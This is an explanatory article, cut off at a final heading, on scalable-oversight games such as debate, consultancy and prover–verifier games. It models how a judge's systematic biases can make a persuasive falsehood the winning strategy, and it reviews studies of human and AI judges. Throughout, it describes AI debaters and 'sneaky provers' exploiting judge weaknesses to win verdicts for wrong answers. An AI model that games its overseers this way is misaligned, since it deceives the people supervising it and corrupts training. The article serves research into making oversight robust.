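# How systematic judge errors shift the equilibria of oversight games

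## Debate, consultancy and prover–verifier games

In an oversight game, AI systems argue or offer solutions before a judge and earn rewards according to the judge's verdict. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and is usually weaker at the task than the players. Researchers study these games as a way to achieve scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do, or fully check, alone. They hope that a judge who would miss a flaw in a solution can still reach the right verdict once someone points it out, and that players rewarded according to verdicts will learn to point out such flaws.

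How well an oversight game works depends on the judge's mistakes, especially systematic ones, which recur under the same conditions. Repeating the judgment does not average these errors out, and players can learn to trigger them, in which case the winning strategy may be a persuasive falsehood. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A predictable error in the judge can move the game's equilibrium away from truthful strategies.

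### The rules of the three games

Suppose Alice, a strong model, must find how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. She submits a solution that subtracts the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5 from 1,000, leaving 300. Each step looks sound, but the solution subtracts the 100 multiples of 10 twice, so the correct answer is 400. A weaker judge must then accept or reject Alice's solution.

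In the simplest setup, Alice plays alone. The judge reads the question and her solution, then votes, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this setup as the baseline in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study of mathematics problems. Alice may reason at length in private beforehand, but the judge sees only the finished solution.

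Consultancy also has a single advocate, but the argument continues over several turns. Alice defends the answer 300, the judge asks questions, and Alice replies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the game as a baseline for debate. In that version, the consultant is randomly assigned one of two answers, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared assigned consultancy with open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer. The difference affects how to interpret results, because an assigned consultant must sometimes defend an answer it would never have given.

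Debate adds an opponent, Bob, who reads Alice's solution and writes a critique, perhaps pointing out that she removed 10 from the count twice because it is a multiple of both 2 and 5. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique before voting. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 version, if Alice's reward is *r*, Bob's is 1 − *r*. The judge votes eight times on each solution, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. A longer form gives Alice a rebuttal. The game is a debate in the strict sense because whatever one side gains, the other loses. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) relaxed this condition in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their critic may agree with the solution, and both players can win or lose together.

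In a prover–verifier game, the judge has its own reward. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) set out the original form, in which the judge, called the verifier, is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game to school mathematics and split the prover into two roles. Both roles earn most for convincing the verifier, but the helpful prover must do so with a correct solution and the sneaky prover with an incorrect one. Alice's 300 would suit the sneaky role. The verifier scores one solution at a time, and the two provers do not respond to each other.

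### Why the verdict is the payoff

Debate and consultancy assign rewards without using the correct answer. If Alice's 300 and a correct 400 win the same share of votes, they earn the same reward. This is deliberate, because the games are meant for questions that have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues point out in the 2026 study that developers can train directly on a key when one exists. They had a key for their own mathematics problems but used it only to measure the results. The prover–verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues is an exception, since its rewards do depend on known answers.

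The truth therefore affects the players only to the extent that the judge's verdict tracks it. On some questions, the verdict tracks the truth closely. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the example of a system of equations, where anyone can establish which side is right. They note that on a question such as which of two immigration policies is better for society, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

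A person who asks a chatbot for a solution and decides whether to believe it is already the judge in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. If that person accepts a wrong solution, the result is one wrong answer. In training, the same mistake also makes similar wrong solutions more likely, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. Michael and colleagues argue that when human evaluators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their feedback teaches models to sound truthful without necessarily being so. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

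Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that the theory behind debate predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged, meaning that training against the judge's verdicts no longer changes their strategies. An experiment with untrained debaters can show whether arguments help the judge, but not which arguments the debaters would settle on after training on many thousands of verdicts.

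### Best responses and equilibria

Game theory has a few terms for the outcomes players settle on. A payoff table from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates these terms well if we treat its two players as a judge and a prover. The judge can skim a solution or check it, and the prover can bluff or take care. The first number in each cell is the judge's payoff and the second is the prover's.

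| | Prover bluffs | Prover takes care |
|---|---|---|
| Judge skims | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Judge checks | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Checking takes the judge one point of effort, and a careful solution is worth two points more to the judge than a bluff. A bluff succeeds only if the judge skims. A careful solution is long and plain, and in this example it succeeds only if the judge checks.

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If the judge skims, the prover's best response is to bluff, which earns 1 point, while taking care earns 0. A dominant strategy is a best response to everything the other player might do. Whether the prover bluffs or takes care, skimming earns the judge one point more than checking, so skimming is the judge's dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest.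 In this table, the only Nash equilibrium is for the judge to skim and the prover to bluff, which earns them 1 point each. If the judge checked and the prover took care instead, the judge would be better off and the prover no worse off.

The judge can avoid this outcome by committing to a strategy first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader fixes a strategy, and the follower sees it and plays a best response. If the judge commits to checking, the prover's best response is to take care, and the judge's payoff rises from 1 to 2. The commitment must be binding, because otherwise the judge would gain by skimming once the careful solution arrived, and a prover who foresaw this would bluff. The judge does even better by committing to check at random 51 per cent of the time. Taking care is then still slightly better for the prover than bluffing, and the judge's average payoff is 2.49.

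The order of moves matters here because the judge's and the prover's interests are only partly opposed. It matters much less between two debaters whose interests are wholly opposed. Conitzer explains that in such games, when players may randomise, the best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so neither side gains by committing first to a randomised strategy.

The judge in a debate often has no payoff. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating the judge as part of the rules of the game, a fixed procedure that turns arguments into rewards. This description fits a frozen judge, which stays the same while the players train. Such a judge is like a leader who has committed to a strategy without choosing it for its effect on the followers. The players respond to the judge's errors as readily as to its correct judgments.

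Designers want honesty to be each player's best response to such a judge. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define the goal for a debate protocol as an honest equilibrium, in which both debaters are honest when they play their best responses and no dishonest answer would have earned either of them more. They add that this must also hold for debaters with realistic limits on computation, or training could never reach the equilibrium.

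### Completeness and soundness

Two standards for judges of this kind come from computer scientists' work on interactive proofs, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. Completeness means the verifier accepts correct claims when the prover argues for them honestly. Soundness means the verifier rejects false claims no matter how the prover argues. In the running example, a complete judge accepts a proper derivation of 400, and a sound judge rejects every defence of 300. Either standard is easy to meet alone, since a judge can be complete by accepting every claim or sound by rejecting every claim.

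Soundness is the harder requirement for a judge with systematic errors to meet, because a single line of argument that reliably gets a false claim accepted violates it. For language models, Kirchner and colleagues require only that the verifier accept most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and rarely accept wrong ones from provers of the same model class that have had limited training to deceive.

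The order of moves affects whether the players can be expected to reach a complete and sound equilibrium. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, every equilibrium is complete and sound. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information about the answer. If both choose at once, there can be an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, since neither gains by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that the verifier could adopt some complete and sound rule, so moving first does not guarantee completeness and soundness for a judge who has no such rule available.

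The same two standards, completeness and soundness, apply to debate, though the player who commits first is sometimes different. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has Alice commit first in *prover–estimator debate*, a protocol in which Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims and Bob assigns each a probability. Completeness requires an Alice that always answers correctly and wins against any Bob, however much computing power Bob has. Soundness requires a Bob that can hold a dishonest Alice in check without much more computation than Alice uses, and the paper can construct such a Bob only after Alice's strategy is fixed.

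### The 2018 proposal and its premise

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a training method. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The agents need to debate only during training; afterwards a user can take the answer without a debate.

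The proposal explicitly assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The counting problem shows why one might believe this. To defend 300, Alice has to explain away every multiple of 10, while Bob needs only one to refute her. If Alice denies that the number 10 drops out twice, the dispute shrinks to whether 10 is divisible by 2 and by 5, which even a weak judge can settle. A debate follows one line of dispute to a point like this and leaves the rest of the argument unexamined, on the assumption that a capable opponent has already picked the weakest point. The hope is that, if the premise holds, both agents will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium.

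Irving and colleagues support debate with an analogy to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. The judge in this result is a fast algorithm, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. It can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking single answers. If it instead judges a debate between perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, a class that includes NP and also problems such as perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. But this judge is chosen to suit the problem and applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough.

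They also stress that no player is forced to lie. Both agents may give the same answer, and neither is told to fool the judge, unlike an assigned consultant or a sneaky prover. A second player who acts as a critic has less of this freedom. If Alice submits the correct answer, 400, and Bob's reward is 1 − *r*, Bob gains only when the judge turns against her solution. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues included a prompt that told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the prompt didn't change his reward.

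The premise depends heavily on the judge. Bob's refutation wins only if the judge gives up a false belief on hearing it, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to rate arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion. The judge must be able to settle the last disputed step, even when it contains unfamiliar terms, and must accept that one refuted point can decide the debate, even when the same player has made another point that still feels convincing. Irving and colleagues think that above some level of judging ability, only the agents' strength limits debate, but they leave open whether people reach that level. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, lists as one of the proposal's limits that people may be too biased, or not clever enough, to judge even the simplest disputed facts.

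Later work keeps this as an explicit condition. Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" among the assumptions of their safety argument, meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions people actually have to judge. They leave out value judgments and limit the argument to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, partly because they expect people's systematic biases to be smaller on such questions.

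## When a judge's error makes a falsehood the winning strategy

Suppose Alice and Bob both answer the counting problem and then debate before a judge. Each may defend the true answer, 400, or the false one, 300. If they defend different answers, whoever defends 400 wins with probability *p*. If they defend the same answer, each wins half the time, because they are equally skilled. The table gives Alice's chance of winning.

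| | Bob defends 400 | Bob defends 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice defends 400 | 1/2 | *p* |
| Alice defends 300 | 1 − *p* | 1/2 |

Defending 400 instead of 300 changes Alice's chance of winning by *p* − 1/2 in either column. When *p* is above 1/2, truth is therefore the dominant strategy for both players, and the only equilibrium is for both to defend 400. When *p* is below 1/2, falsehood is dominant and both defend 300. When *p* equals 1/2, neither answer has an advantage, and every combination is an equilibrium.

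The best response depends only on the sign of *p* − 1/2, so a small change in the judge can reverse the outcome. Debaters who play their best responses give only true answers if the judge sides with the truth in 51 debates out of 100, and only false answers if that figure drops to 49. The size of the advantage still affects training, because at 51 per cent an honest debater wins just one more debate in a hundred than an even split would give, and a learning algorithm may need a great many debates to detect that.

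### Random flips and persuasive devices

Several things can influence a verdict at once, and log-odds make it easy to add them up. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a chance of one half. Suppose that truth beats falsehood with log-odds

*t* + *s*<sub>T</sub> − *s*<sub>F</sub>

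Here *t* is truth's margin, or how strongly the judge favours the true answer when both sides argue plainly. The other two terms are what the true side and the false side gain from a persuasive device. Truth is the best response as long as the sum is positive, so falsehood becomes the better choice once the false side's gain exceeds the true side's by more than *t*. With *t* = 1 and no device, truth wins 73 per cent of the time.

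Now suppose the judge reaches verdicts in the same way but reverses one in five at random. Truth then wins 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 73 plus 0.2 × 27). Defending 400 is still the better strategy, though by a smaller margin. Random reversals move *p* closer to 1/2, but never past it if they affect fewer than half of verdicts.

A second judge makes no random flips but is swayed by a confident tone. Either side can adopt one, adding 1.5 to its log-odds of winning. The table shows how often the true answer wins.

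| | False side argues plainly | False side sounds confident |
|---|---|---|
| True side argues plainly | 73% | 38% |
| True side sounds confident | 92% | 73% |

If both debaters sound confident, the effects cancel and the truthful one wins 73 per cent of the time, the same as if neither did. But a truthful debater who doesn't sound confident wins only 38 per cent of the time against an opponent who does, so both adopt the tone. The equilibrium answer is still 400, but the debaters argue for it in a tone that gives the judge no evidence about who is right.

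A third judge is swayed by short calculations. The false answer, 300, comes from a short one, 1,000 − 500 − 200, while the true answer, 400, needs a further step to add back the multiples of 10. Only the debater defending 300 can exploit this bias. If doing so is again worth 1.5, the true answer wins 38 per cent of the time and defending the false one becomes the dominant strategy. Against an opponent who defends 400, a debater who switches from 400 to 300 raises their chance of winning from 50 to 62 per cent. Random flips at a rate of 0.2 would raise the true answer's share of wins to 43 per cent, but defending 300 would still be the better strategy.

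Many devices fall between these extremes: both sides can use them, but one side gains more. If a device is worth 1.5 to the false side and 0.6 to the true side, truth wins 52.5 per cent of the time and remains optimal. If the device is worth only 0.4 to the true side, truth wins 47.5 per cent of the time and is no longer optimal. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) similarly models the judge as adding up the evidential weight of the debaters' initial answers and later messages. In that model, too, debate corrects errors when debaters can justify their answers well and are more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer.

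### Three distinctions between errors

Knowing that a judge's error is systematic rather than random is not enough to determine which answer wins. The judge swayed by tone and the judge swayed by short calculations both err systematically, so repeated judging would not help with either. Yet telling the truth remains the optimal strategy with only one of them.

The difference arises because some errors are truth-independent and others are truth-correlated. A bias towards a confident tone helps true and false claims equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them, whereas a bias towards short working helps the false claim more. A truth-correlated error can also favour the truth. For example, a judge may give too much weight to detailed working on a question where only the correct answer has detailed working to show, which makes honesty a more rewarding strategy.

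It also matters whether an error favours a role or an answer. Suppose the judge gives the last speaker a bonus of 1.5 in log-odds, and Bob always speaks last. If Bob defends 400, the true answer, Alice wins 18 per cent of debates by defending 400 as well and 8 per cent by defending 300. If Bob defends 300, she wins 38 per cent by defending 400 and 18 per cent by defending 300. The bonus makes Alice likely to lose, but it helps Bob by the same amount whichever answers they defend, so defending the true answer remains the dominant strategy for both.

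With such a judge, an experimenter who always had the true side speak first would see it win 38 per cent of debates and might conclude that falsehood was the better strategy. If the order were random, truth would win about 65 per cent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) avoids this problem by not letting either debater see the other's argument from the same round. It cites evidence from Carro and colleagues (2025) that sequential turns can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

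A bias towards an answer is harder to remove by changing the rules. The judge who likes short calculations will be wrong about the counting problem but right about any question where the shortest calculation is correct. The preference might look harmless or even useful across a large set of questions, but on each question it helps either the truth or the falsehood, and the debaters can see which.

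### Average accuracy and best responses

A judge who is more accurate on average can still end up with more false answers. Suppose one judge sides with the truth 90 per cent of the time on four fifths of questions and 30 per cent of the time on the rest, an average of 78 per cent, while another sides with the truth 60 per cent of the time on every question. If the debaters can tell the two kinds of question apart, they will give the first judge false answers on a fifth of questions and the second judge true answers on all of them. Average accuracy would determine which answers win only if debaters could not recognise the judge's weak spots and so had to follow the same policy on every question. Training gives them many chances to find those weak spots. In a test with untrained players, the judge who is vulnerable to short calculations would side with the truth 73 per cent of the time as long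 as no player thought to offer one.

Accuracy against best responses can also be higher than a simple test suggests. In an experiment from the 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its nonzero pixels, then froze it and used it as the judge. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, two players saw the whole image, one claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. A search program with full access to the judge picked each move after trying 10,000 continuations, so play came close to best responses. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images, even though the liar needed only one of the nine false digits to succeed. With four pixels instead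 of six, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2 per cent and the honest player's win rate was 85.2 per cent.

Part of the improvement comes from an easier task, since the judge in these debates compared two digits instead of ten. Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge's top choice among all ten was wrong. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. The order of moves also mattered. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4 per cent of the time when moving second and 51.0 per cent when moving first.

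Successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly evenly across the digits. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which prevented the honest player from pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright. On the 11 per cent of images where some lie won, a debater free to choose a side would do best to lie, however well the judge did on the other images.

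*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes the same distinction between averages and single questions in the theory of debate. Training debaters to maximise their average win rate can lead to an equilibrium that is honest on all but a small fraction of questions. The paper's protocol offers the stronger guarantee that honesty is the best policy on each question. The difference matters in practice because that small fraction can include the questions with the highest stakes.

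Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, measure a judge's error by how often the wrong side wins when both sides respond optimally to the judge's rule. In their model, the judge announces a rule for choosing the winner, and the facts determine which arguments each side can make. Heckett and Conitzer calculate the error for each possible set of facts, then average the results, giving more weight to cases where a wrong verdict does more harm.

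In one example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went along with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite aims each submit four historical examples, and the politician checks that each one is genuine. One economist has 32 examples and the other has 8, but the politician does not know who has more, and both can easily supply four. The solution is for the politician to set an arbitrary condition, such as asking for examples from countries with seven-letter names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have enough that qualify.

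Under a more systematic rule, the politician doesn't weigh the examples, but puts every possible set of four in a random order, announces the order in advance, and lets the higher-ranked submission win. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the other economist only 70, so the wrong side holds the highest-ranked set available to either of them about 0.2 per cent of the time.

The rule works because the right side has more arguments that pass the check. If the judge could not check them and the false side could invent examples freely, the rule would favour the false side. Finding a good rule can also be difficult. Heckett and Conitzer proved that measuring the error of a given rule takes polynomial time, but that deciding whether any rule avoids error altogether is NP-complete.

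### Feature debates and judges with limited patience

Unlike the earlier judges, who erred because something swayed them, the judge Kovařík and Carey describe has no such bias and errs because time runs out. In their *feature debate*, the world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of those features. Two debaters who know the whole list each name an answer, then take turns revealing features, *N* each. The judge starts with correct probabilities for every possible world and updates correctly on each feature, but does not consider why a debater chose to reveal it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, and the *debate error* is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

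One debater tries to raise the judge's belief and the other tries to lower it. The final belief may depend on who argues second, because that debater can respond to everything. Suppose it ends at 0.3 when the debater arguing for the lower answer goes second, and at 0.7 when the other debater does. Kovařík and Carey proved that if the order is random, the optimal answers are exactly those from 0.3 to 0.7. The worst possible debate error is the distance from the truth to the farther end of this range. If the truth is 0.5, the error can reach 0.2, and if the truth is 0.9, it can reach 0.6.

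Kovařík and Carey derive a practical test from this result. If reversing the order of argument changes the rewards substantially, the range of optimal answers is wide and the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Similar rewards in both orders are weaker evidence that the debate does track the truth, because both orders can lead the judge to the same wrong belief.

A falsehood can win when the debate is too short. If the answer depends on at most *N* features, where *N* is the number each debater can reveal, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so truth wins. This can fail with just one more feature. Suppose a claim is true only if *N* + 1 conditions all hold, and the judge considers it almost impossible until every condition has been shown. An honest debater can show only *N* of them, and the opponent spends every turn on irrelevant facts, so the judge rejects the claim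 even when it is true. In the worst case, the debate error is 1, the largest possible, whichever side goes second.

Suppose the question is whether an odd number of *N* + 1 switches are on. Until the judge has seen every switch, the judge's probability of an odd number stays at 1/2, so both debaters do best to answer 1/2. The true answer is always 0 or 1, so the expected error is 1/2. In a variant where the judge expects most switches to be off, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer each time a debater reveals a switch that is on.

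A dishonest debater can also use up the honest side's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe a question in which an unlikely problem has an equally unlikely fix. Neither affects the judge's belief until someone mentions the problem. The judge's belief in the true answer then drops sharply, and the honest debater must spend a turn explaining the fix. If the fix takes several turns to explain, each such objection takes more turns to answer than to raise, and the judge may run out of patience before the honest side finishes.

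Feature debates do better when the pieces of evidence are independent, like separate points for and against buying a car. Each revealed feature then adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds. One debater picks the strongest points in favour, the other picks the strongest points against, and the order no longer matters. The remaining error comes from the points that neither debater had time to make. If the question depends on at most *K* features and debaters make their strongest points first, the final belief can differ from the truth by at most (*K* − 2*N*) times the larger of the two debaters' last points.

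For example, suppose ten features matter, each debater reveals three, and neither side's third feature shifts the log-odds by more than 0.2. The four unrevealed features can then shift the log-odds by at most 0.8 in total. If the judge ends at log-odds of 1.2, or 77 per cent, hearing all ten features would have left the judge between 60 and 88 per cent.

Kovařík and Carey also found a favourable case in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature and each feature matters less than the one before. If the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on, the strategy in their proof limits the error to about 0.11 after 15 rounds and less than 0.01 after 55.

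They leave biased judges mostly to future work. They suggest modelling one by giving the judge wrong starting probabilities and calculating rewards from the resulting beliefs, and they warn that failures which occur only in the worst worlds for an unbiased judge might become normal for a biased one. Suppose the evidence is independent, the judge starts by leaning towards the false answer by 1.5, and the honest side gains 0.3 more than its opponent in each round. The two sides are level after five rounds, and the sixth turns the verdict to the true answer.

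More rounds of debate can correct a judge's wrong starting belief, but they can make the verdict worse if the judge also weighs the arguments wrongly. If the judge overrates each of the false side's arguments by 0.4, every round moves the verdict 0.1 further from the truth.

### Merits and effort in court

Economists have studied a similar contest between truth and persuasion in lawsuits, where persuasion costs money. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, made each side's success depend on the defendant's true degree of fault and on how much effort each side invests. Friehe and Wohlschlegel (2018), in *Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems*, give a simple version of the formula. If *m* is the strength of the plaintiff's case, between 0 and 1, and the plaintiff and defendant spend *x* and *y*, the plaintiff wins with probability

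*mx* / (*mx* + (1 − *m*)*y*)

In log-odds, this is log(*m*/(1 − *m*)) + log *x* − log *y*. The merits correspond to truth's margin, and each side's spending corresponds to a persuasive device.

When both sides have the same amount at stake, they spend equally in equilibrium, and the plaintiff's chance of winning equals *m*. With 100 at stake and *m* = 0.7, each side spends 21 and the plaintiff wins 70 per cent of the time. The spending has no net effect on the verdict, just as a confident tone has none when both debaters adopt it, but either side would do worse if it alone stopped spending.

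Hirshleifer and Osborne define a just outcome as one in which the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault. Litigants cannot switch sides, so if the stronger case wins 70 per cent of the time, the party with the weaker case wins the other 30 per cent. But if the truth wins 70 per cent of the time in a debate, both debaters will defend it, because they can choose their answers.

Unequal stakes can reverse the advantage. In this model, each side spends in proportion to what it stands to lose, so a defendant with three times as much at stake spends three times as much. A plaintiff with *m* = 0.7 then wins only 44 per cent of the time, although the court favours neither side. The size of this effect depends on how decisive effort is compared with fault, which Hirshleifer and Osborne identify as what determines whether outcomes are just. If the spending terms counted for half as much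 in the log-odds, the same plaintiff would win 57 per cent of the time.

The stakes can also favour the party with the stronger case. Friehe and Wohlschlegel found that a right of appeal gives that party more to gain at trial, because winning there makes the appeal less closely contested. The party therefore spends more and wins more often than the merits alone would imply.

Courts can also favour a role, and in a lawsuit each role comes with a fixed position to defend. *Argumentation Quantity and Quality* (Osório and Luppi, 2019) compares earlier models using a general formula with one term for the merits and another for bias towards or against the defendant. In the model in *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019), the two sides spend the same amount in equilibrium, but a demanding standard of proof helps the defendant. A plaintiff with a very strong case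 wins almost every time when the claim need only be more likely than not, but just 25 per cent of the time under a standard comparable to "beyond a reasonable doubt". The last speaker's bonus did not change which answer debaters should defend, but a plaintiff with a good case cannot switch sides to avoid the court's bias.

Osório and Luppi also propose a formula that limits how much effort can change the chance of winning. They assume that part of every argument is unsound and that the opponent can use this part to their own advantage. If 90 per cent of the plaintiff's argument is sound and 60 per cent of the defendant's, equal spending gives the plaintiff a 65 per cent chance of winning. However much the defendant spends, that chance never falls below 40 per cent. The limit protects the stronger case from near-certain defeat, but a rich enough opponent can still make it more likely to lose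 than to win.

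## Which errors human and AI judges make in debates

Whether a persuasive device favours lying depends on how much more it helps the false side than the true one. Measuring this requires giving the same device to each side in turn, in debates with a known answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues did this at Brown University with human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

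### Four rhetorical devices in detective debates

Liu and colleagues had language models debate four short detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original puzzle had found them the most suspicious. Each side gave an account of the facts, then an accusation, then a rebuttal. Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions, in which the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to use a device and left the opponent's speeches unchanged. This made 68 debates, with each device on the true side as often as on the false side.

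The judges were 369 people, who each read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right.

| Device | What the side using it did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to a fact from its opening as the standard for weighing everything else | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Relied on a flawed form of argument, such as a straw man or a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
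| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| All four combined | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

Only the combined effect was statistically significant. About 75 people saw each device, too few to establish an effect for any single device or to tell which was strongest. Part of the verbosity effect may be reasonable, since the longer argument contained more evidence.

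The 8.6 points is half the gap between two rates. People sided with the first speaker 66.9 per cent of the time when that speaker used a device, and 49.7 per cent of the time when the second speaker did. In plain debates, where neither speaker used a device, the rate was 70.8 per cent, so using a device gained the second speaker about 21 points and the first speaker nothing. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this split is uncertain.

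Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if the device moved at least one model towards the side using it and moved none away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result therefore applies to devices that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and unscreened jargon or repetition might have a smaller effect.

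The error appears to be truth-independent, though the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues did not report separately how much the true and false sides gained, but their accuracy figures allow a rough check. If the devices had helped false accusations more than true ones, accuracy would have been lower in the altered debates. People named the culprit in 51.4 per cent of plain debates and 51.5 per cent of altered ones, but with so few plain debates, the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference. The six AI models chose the culprit 54 per cent of the time in plain debates, 78 per cent when the true side used a device and 28 per cent when the false side did. The gains of 24 and 27 points are nearly equal, but the screening replaced versions that failed, which could have hidden a difference.

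Using a device raised a side's log-odds of winning by about 0.37. If only the false side could use one, telling the truth would still be the better strategy before a judge who sided with the truth in more than 59 per cent of debates without devices. These judges did so close to 50 per cent of the time, so even a slight advantage for the false side could have made lying the better strategy.

People who correctly identified which side was using a device agreed with that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But they were no better at naming the culprit (52 per cent against 51). One would expect this from a truth-independent error, because distrusting the side with the device leads judges away from the right answer as often as towards it.

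Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. They attribute the gap to speaking order. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the second pair of stories may have been harder.

### Trust in an answer the model has already given

A person checking an AI system's work often knows the system's answer and may be inclined to believe it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether doing research corrects this. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-answer questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a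 final estimate. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its accuracy was 75 per cent. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

Final accuracy was 74 per cent without the list and 73 per cent with it, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Their comments suggest this was partly because they often took finding nothing that contradicted the answer as confirmation.

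Trust of this kind helps whichever answer the model gives, true or false, so the error is truth-independent for a lone adviser who can choose an answer. Participants still moved about 0.7 further in log-odds towards right answers than towards wrong ones. In a debate, the same trust could become truth-correlated. If the judge knew which answer the model normally gave, the debater defending that answer would have an advantage, which would favour the falsehood on questions where the model was wrong.

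Reading arguments for both answers can reduce people's trust in the model. The extended version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people each answered four similar questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group moved towards the model's own answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others, and was right more often when the model was wrong. But overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because trusting the model less also lowers accuracy when the model is right.

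Trust can also make an oversight method look more effective than it is. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they did not.

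A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone detecting a mistake. Suppose the person knows 40 per cent of the answers, and the model is right 60 per cent of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 76 per cent, which is the 40 per cent the person knows plus 60 per cent of the rest. The person stops adding to the score once the model knows everything they know.

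Given the reanalysis, the 2022 result is weak evidence that people can tell when a more capable model is wrong. The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. The pattern was also absent from a second task, in which people answered questions about stories they had no time to read in full and so could rarely rely on their own knowledge.

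### Debate and prior beliefs

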